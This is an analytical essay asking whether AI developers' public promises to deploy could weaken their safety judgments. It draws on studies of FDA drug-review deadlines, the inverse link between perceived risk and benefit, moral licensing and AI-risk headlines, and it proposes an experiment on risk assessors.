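For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Patients' groups and drug companies complained about the delays, and Congress arranged for companies to pay fees that the agency would use to hire more staff. In return, the agency would aim to decide on nine out of ten applications by a fixed deadline. The deadline was six months for drugs that filled an urgent need and 12 months for others, shortened to ten months from 1997. No law strictly requires the agency to meet these deadlines, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out, but missing too many could have cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees.

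A deadline with a financial penalty is a sharper test of pressure than any general promise to deploy, because researchers know exactly when to look for haste. A general promise usually names no model or date, so it is hard to say when it should affect a company's behaviour. If even a deadline with a penalty did no harm, there would be much less reason to worry about an undated promise. But harm from a deadline would not show that undated promises are harmful too.

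Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the FDA approved many drugs in the weeks before its deadlines, and that these drugs later had more safety problems. The odds that a company or the agency would withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline as for other drugs. The odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high.

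The FDA disputed the data. Its staff tried to reproduce the results and couldn't, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. That leaves few drugs for comparison, and those few may be unusual. For example, a drug approved months early may be obviously safe.

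Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with a longer series, first examining the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Approvals bunched in the deadline months only after the deadlines were introduced. When the limit for ordinary drugs went from 12 months to ten, the peak moved to the tenth month. It is hard to think of a cause other than the deadline.

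They then looked at safety problems among 337 drugs submitted after the deadlines began.

| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved in the last two months, compared with other drugs | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 times as high | Yes |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times as high | Yes |
| Some forms of the drug, such as one size of tablet, discontinued | 1.54 times as high | No |

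An odds ratio of 6.92 can sound more alarming than it is. If 2% of other drugs were eventually withdrawn, it would mean that about 12% of the last-minute drugs were. That is a large difference, but most of the last-minute drugs would still stay on the market. Withdrawals are also rare, so a few more or fewer could change the estimate considerably.

The bigger difficulty is that hard cases take longer. A drug with worrying side effects may take until the deadline to review and later cause problems because it was always dangerous, not because its review was rushed. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease each drug treated, how new the treatment was and how experienced its maker was. They also compared last-minute drugs with drugs approved after a similar length of time in the years before deadlines, and the pattern held. These checks deal with much of the objection, though reviewers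 may know of difficulties with a drug that no database records.

Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest that the harm may come about because reviewers run out of time at the end, when they should be discussing what the label will say and how to warn doctors about the risks. If the same is true of AI, a company in a hurry would probably still run its main tests but cut short the later work, such as deciding which users should get a dangerous capability and checking that the safeguards work together.

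Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the deadlines may have been worth having anyway. KFF Health News reported that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. A drug that saves 1,000 lives a year would save nearly 1,200 more people if it arrived 14 months earlier. But Congress gave the agency money for more reviewers at the same time as the deadlines, and the extra reviewers may have produced much of the speedup without causing any of the last-minute haste.

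Officials also hurry when nobody has set them a deadline. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) studied drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators approved far more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. December accounted for 18.64% of approvals, more than twice its share of the year. Drugs approved in these rushes were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths. Cohen and colleagues think regulators were trying to meet informal targets for how much to finish by a given date.

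This result weakens the case against written promises to deploy. If a regulator that sells nothing will rush a drug through before the holidays, an AI company could rush a model through before a conference or a share offering, whatever its safety framework says about benefits. Those deadlines would remain even if the company deleted the promise.

### How hearing about benefits changes perceived risk

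A statement about a model's benefits could change how dangerous the model seems to the people who apply the safety rules, even though the rules stay the same. *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) examined judgments of many activities and technologies, and found that people who thought something was very risky tended to think it brought little benefit, and the reverse. This is odd because people usually abandon things that are both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous technologies still in use should be fairly beneficial. The study linked the pattern to people's overall opinion of a technology. Those who like it see large benefits and small risks.

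That study could not show whether hearing about benefits causes people to see less risk. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* by giving people short texts about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Each text described either the technology's benefits or its risks as high or low. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although the text gave no information about risk. In another experiment, people who had to answer quickly were more likely to treat high risk and low benefit as going together.

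Efendić and colleagues repeated the main experiment with larger samples in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021) and again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risks and benefits for all three technologies. Unlike in the original experiment, telling people that benefits were low did not change their view of the risk. This difference matters little for safety frameworks, which nearly always describe the benefits of AI as large.

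Most of the people in these experiments were not experts and had only a few sentences to go on. A committee that has just read 100 pages of test results has less need to rely on its general opinion of AI. But experts' feelings can still affect how they judge risk. *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic and colleagues, 2004) describes a study in which British toxicologists rated how good or bad various chemicals seemed, then judged the risk from exposures less than a hundredth of the level that would concern a regulator. The risks should all have been tiny, but the toxicologists still rated them higher for the chemicals they disliked.

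AI companies have more reason for concern than the toxicologists, because their evidence is often ambiguous and their staff mostly like the technology. But the staff already know that AI might help cure diseases, so a sentence about it in the preamble adds nothing to what they believe. The people in Finucane's experiment, by contrast, read a text meant to change their minds. The preamble therefore probably has a much smaller effect than choosing to work at an AI company.

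The same psychology can bias net-benefit tests in either direction. If a high estimate of a model's benefits lowers the estimate of its risk, the benefits count twice in its favor. If frightening test results make the benefits look smaller, the company may hold back a model it should release. A simple precaution would be to have separate groups estimate the benefits and the risk, and write down their answers before seeing each other's.

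Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, showed headlines to 10,800 people across three experiments. Some headlines were about AI causing a catastrophe, some about harms it already causes and some about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. This gives little support to critics who suspect that companies talk about extinction to distract from everyday problems.

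But the experiment was about news headlines, and readers may respond differently to a company describing its own product. They might trust a developer more because it admits to dangers, or discount its claims about curing cancer because it has something to sell. Opinions about AI in general are also quite different from a decision to release one model.

### Whether good deeds excuse bad ones

A company that has published a safety pledge might feel freer to take risks because it has already shown that it is responsible. Psychologists call this moral licensing. In an early experiment, reported in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001), people who had a chance to reject sexist statements were later more willing to say that a particular job would suit a man better.

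For a while, the evidence for moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing something good, looked solid. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person who had just done something good would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who had not about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

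However, journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Small experiments reach statistical significance only when their results are large, so if the others go unpublished, the published average will be too high. Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this in two ways in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* One method, which models how likely a study is to be published, reduced the effect to 0.18, which would turn the 59% into 55%. The other, which estimates what a perfectly precise study would find, gave −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

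A field experiment comes closer to a company's situation. List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 1,500 people for a short job and told some of them about the employer's charitable work, which raised the number who shirked among those told by 24%. The workers seem to have taken some moral credit for the employer's good deeds, much as a researcher might for working at a company known for safety. But they were temporary staff doing simple tasks, with little reason to care what happened to the firm afterwards.

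Even if licensing is real, critics who use it to argue against promises to build would have to object to safety pledges as well, because a promise to test for dangerous capabilities could excuse later carelessness just as a promise to cure cancer could. Public promises can also restrain people, and the studies of licensing can't be used to predict which effect would be stronger among an AI company's leaders.

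### How far the results carry over to AI developers

| Evidence | Claim it bears on | Where the inference is direct, by analogy or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Shifted thresholds, but only through weak self-regulation | By analogy for codes with self-set targets and no penalties. Fails for promises to build, which the studies did not isolate. |
| Drug deadlines | Pressure to deploy | By analogy for launches with a date and a cost for missing it. Fails for promises with no date. |
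| Perceived risk and benefit | Obscured tradeoffs | Fairly direct for members of the public who read about AI's benefits. By analogy for staff who assess a model. |
| Headlines about AI | Obscured tradeoffs | Direct for public worry about AI. Fails for decisions about releasing a model. |
| Moral licensing | Shifted thresholds | Fails for now, because the effect may be close to zero. |

The drug studies probably deserve the most weight. Like the people who review a frontier model, FDA reviewers are experts who must decide whether a product is safe enough while others wait for it. The main difference is that the FDA does not profit from the drugs it approves, so an AI company should be more prone to haste, unless fear of lawsuits and lost customers makes it more careful. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of measurable and unmeasurable work, a deadline would reduce caution in either organisation,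 because a missed deadline is much easier to see than a shortened discussion.

Researchers could test the effect on AI developers much more directly. They could give risk assessors the same results from a dangerous-capability test, give a random half an extra page about the model's benefits, and tell a separately chosen random half that the launch is in two weeks. The assessors would then say whether they would release the model and how large they think the risk is. The researchers would need about 350 assessors to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Any one company's safety team probably couldn't supply that many, so several developers would have to take part.
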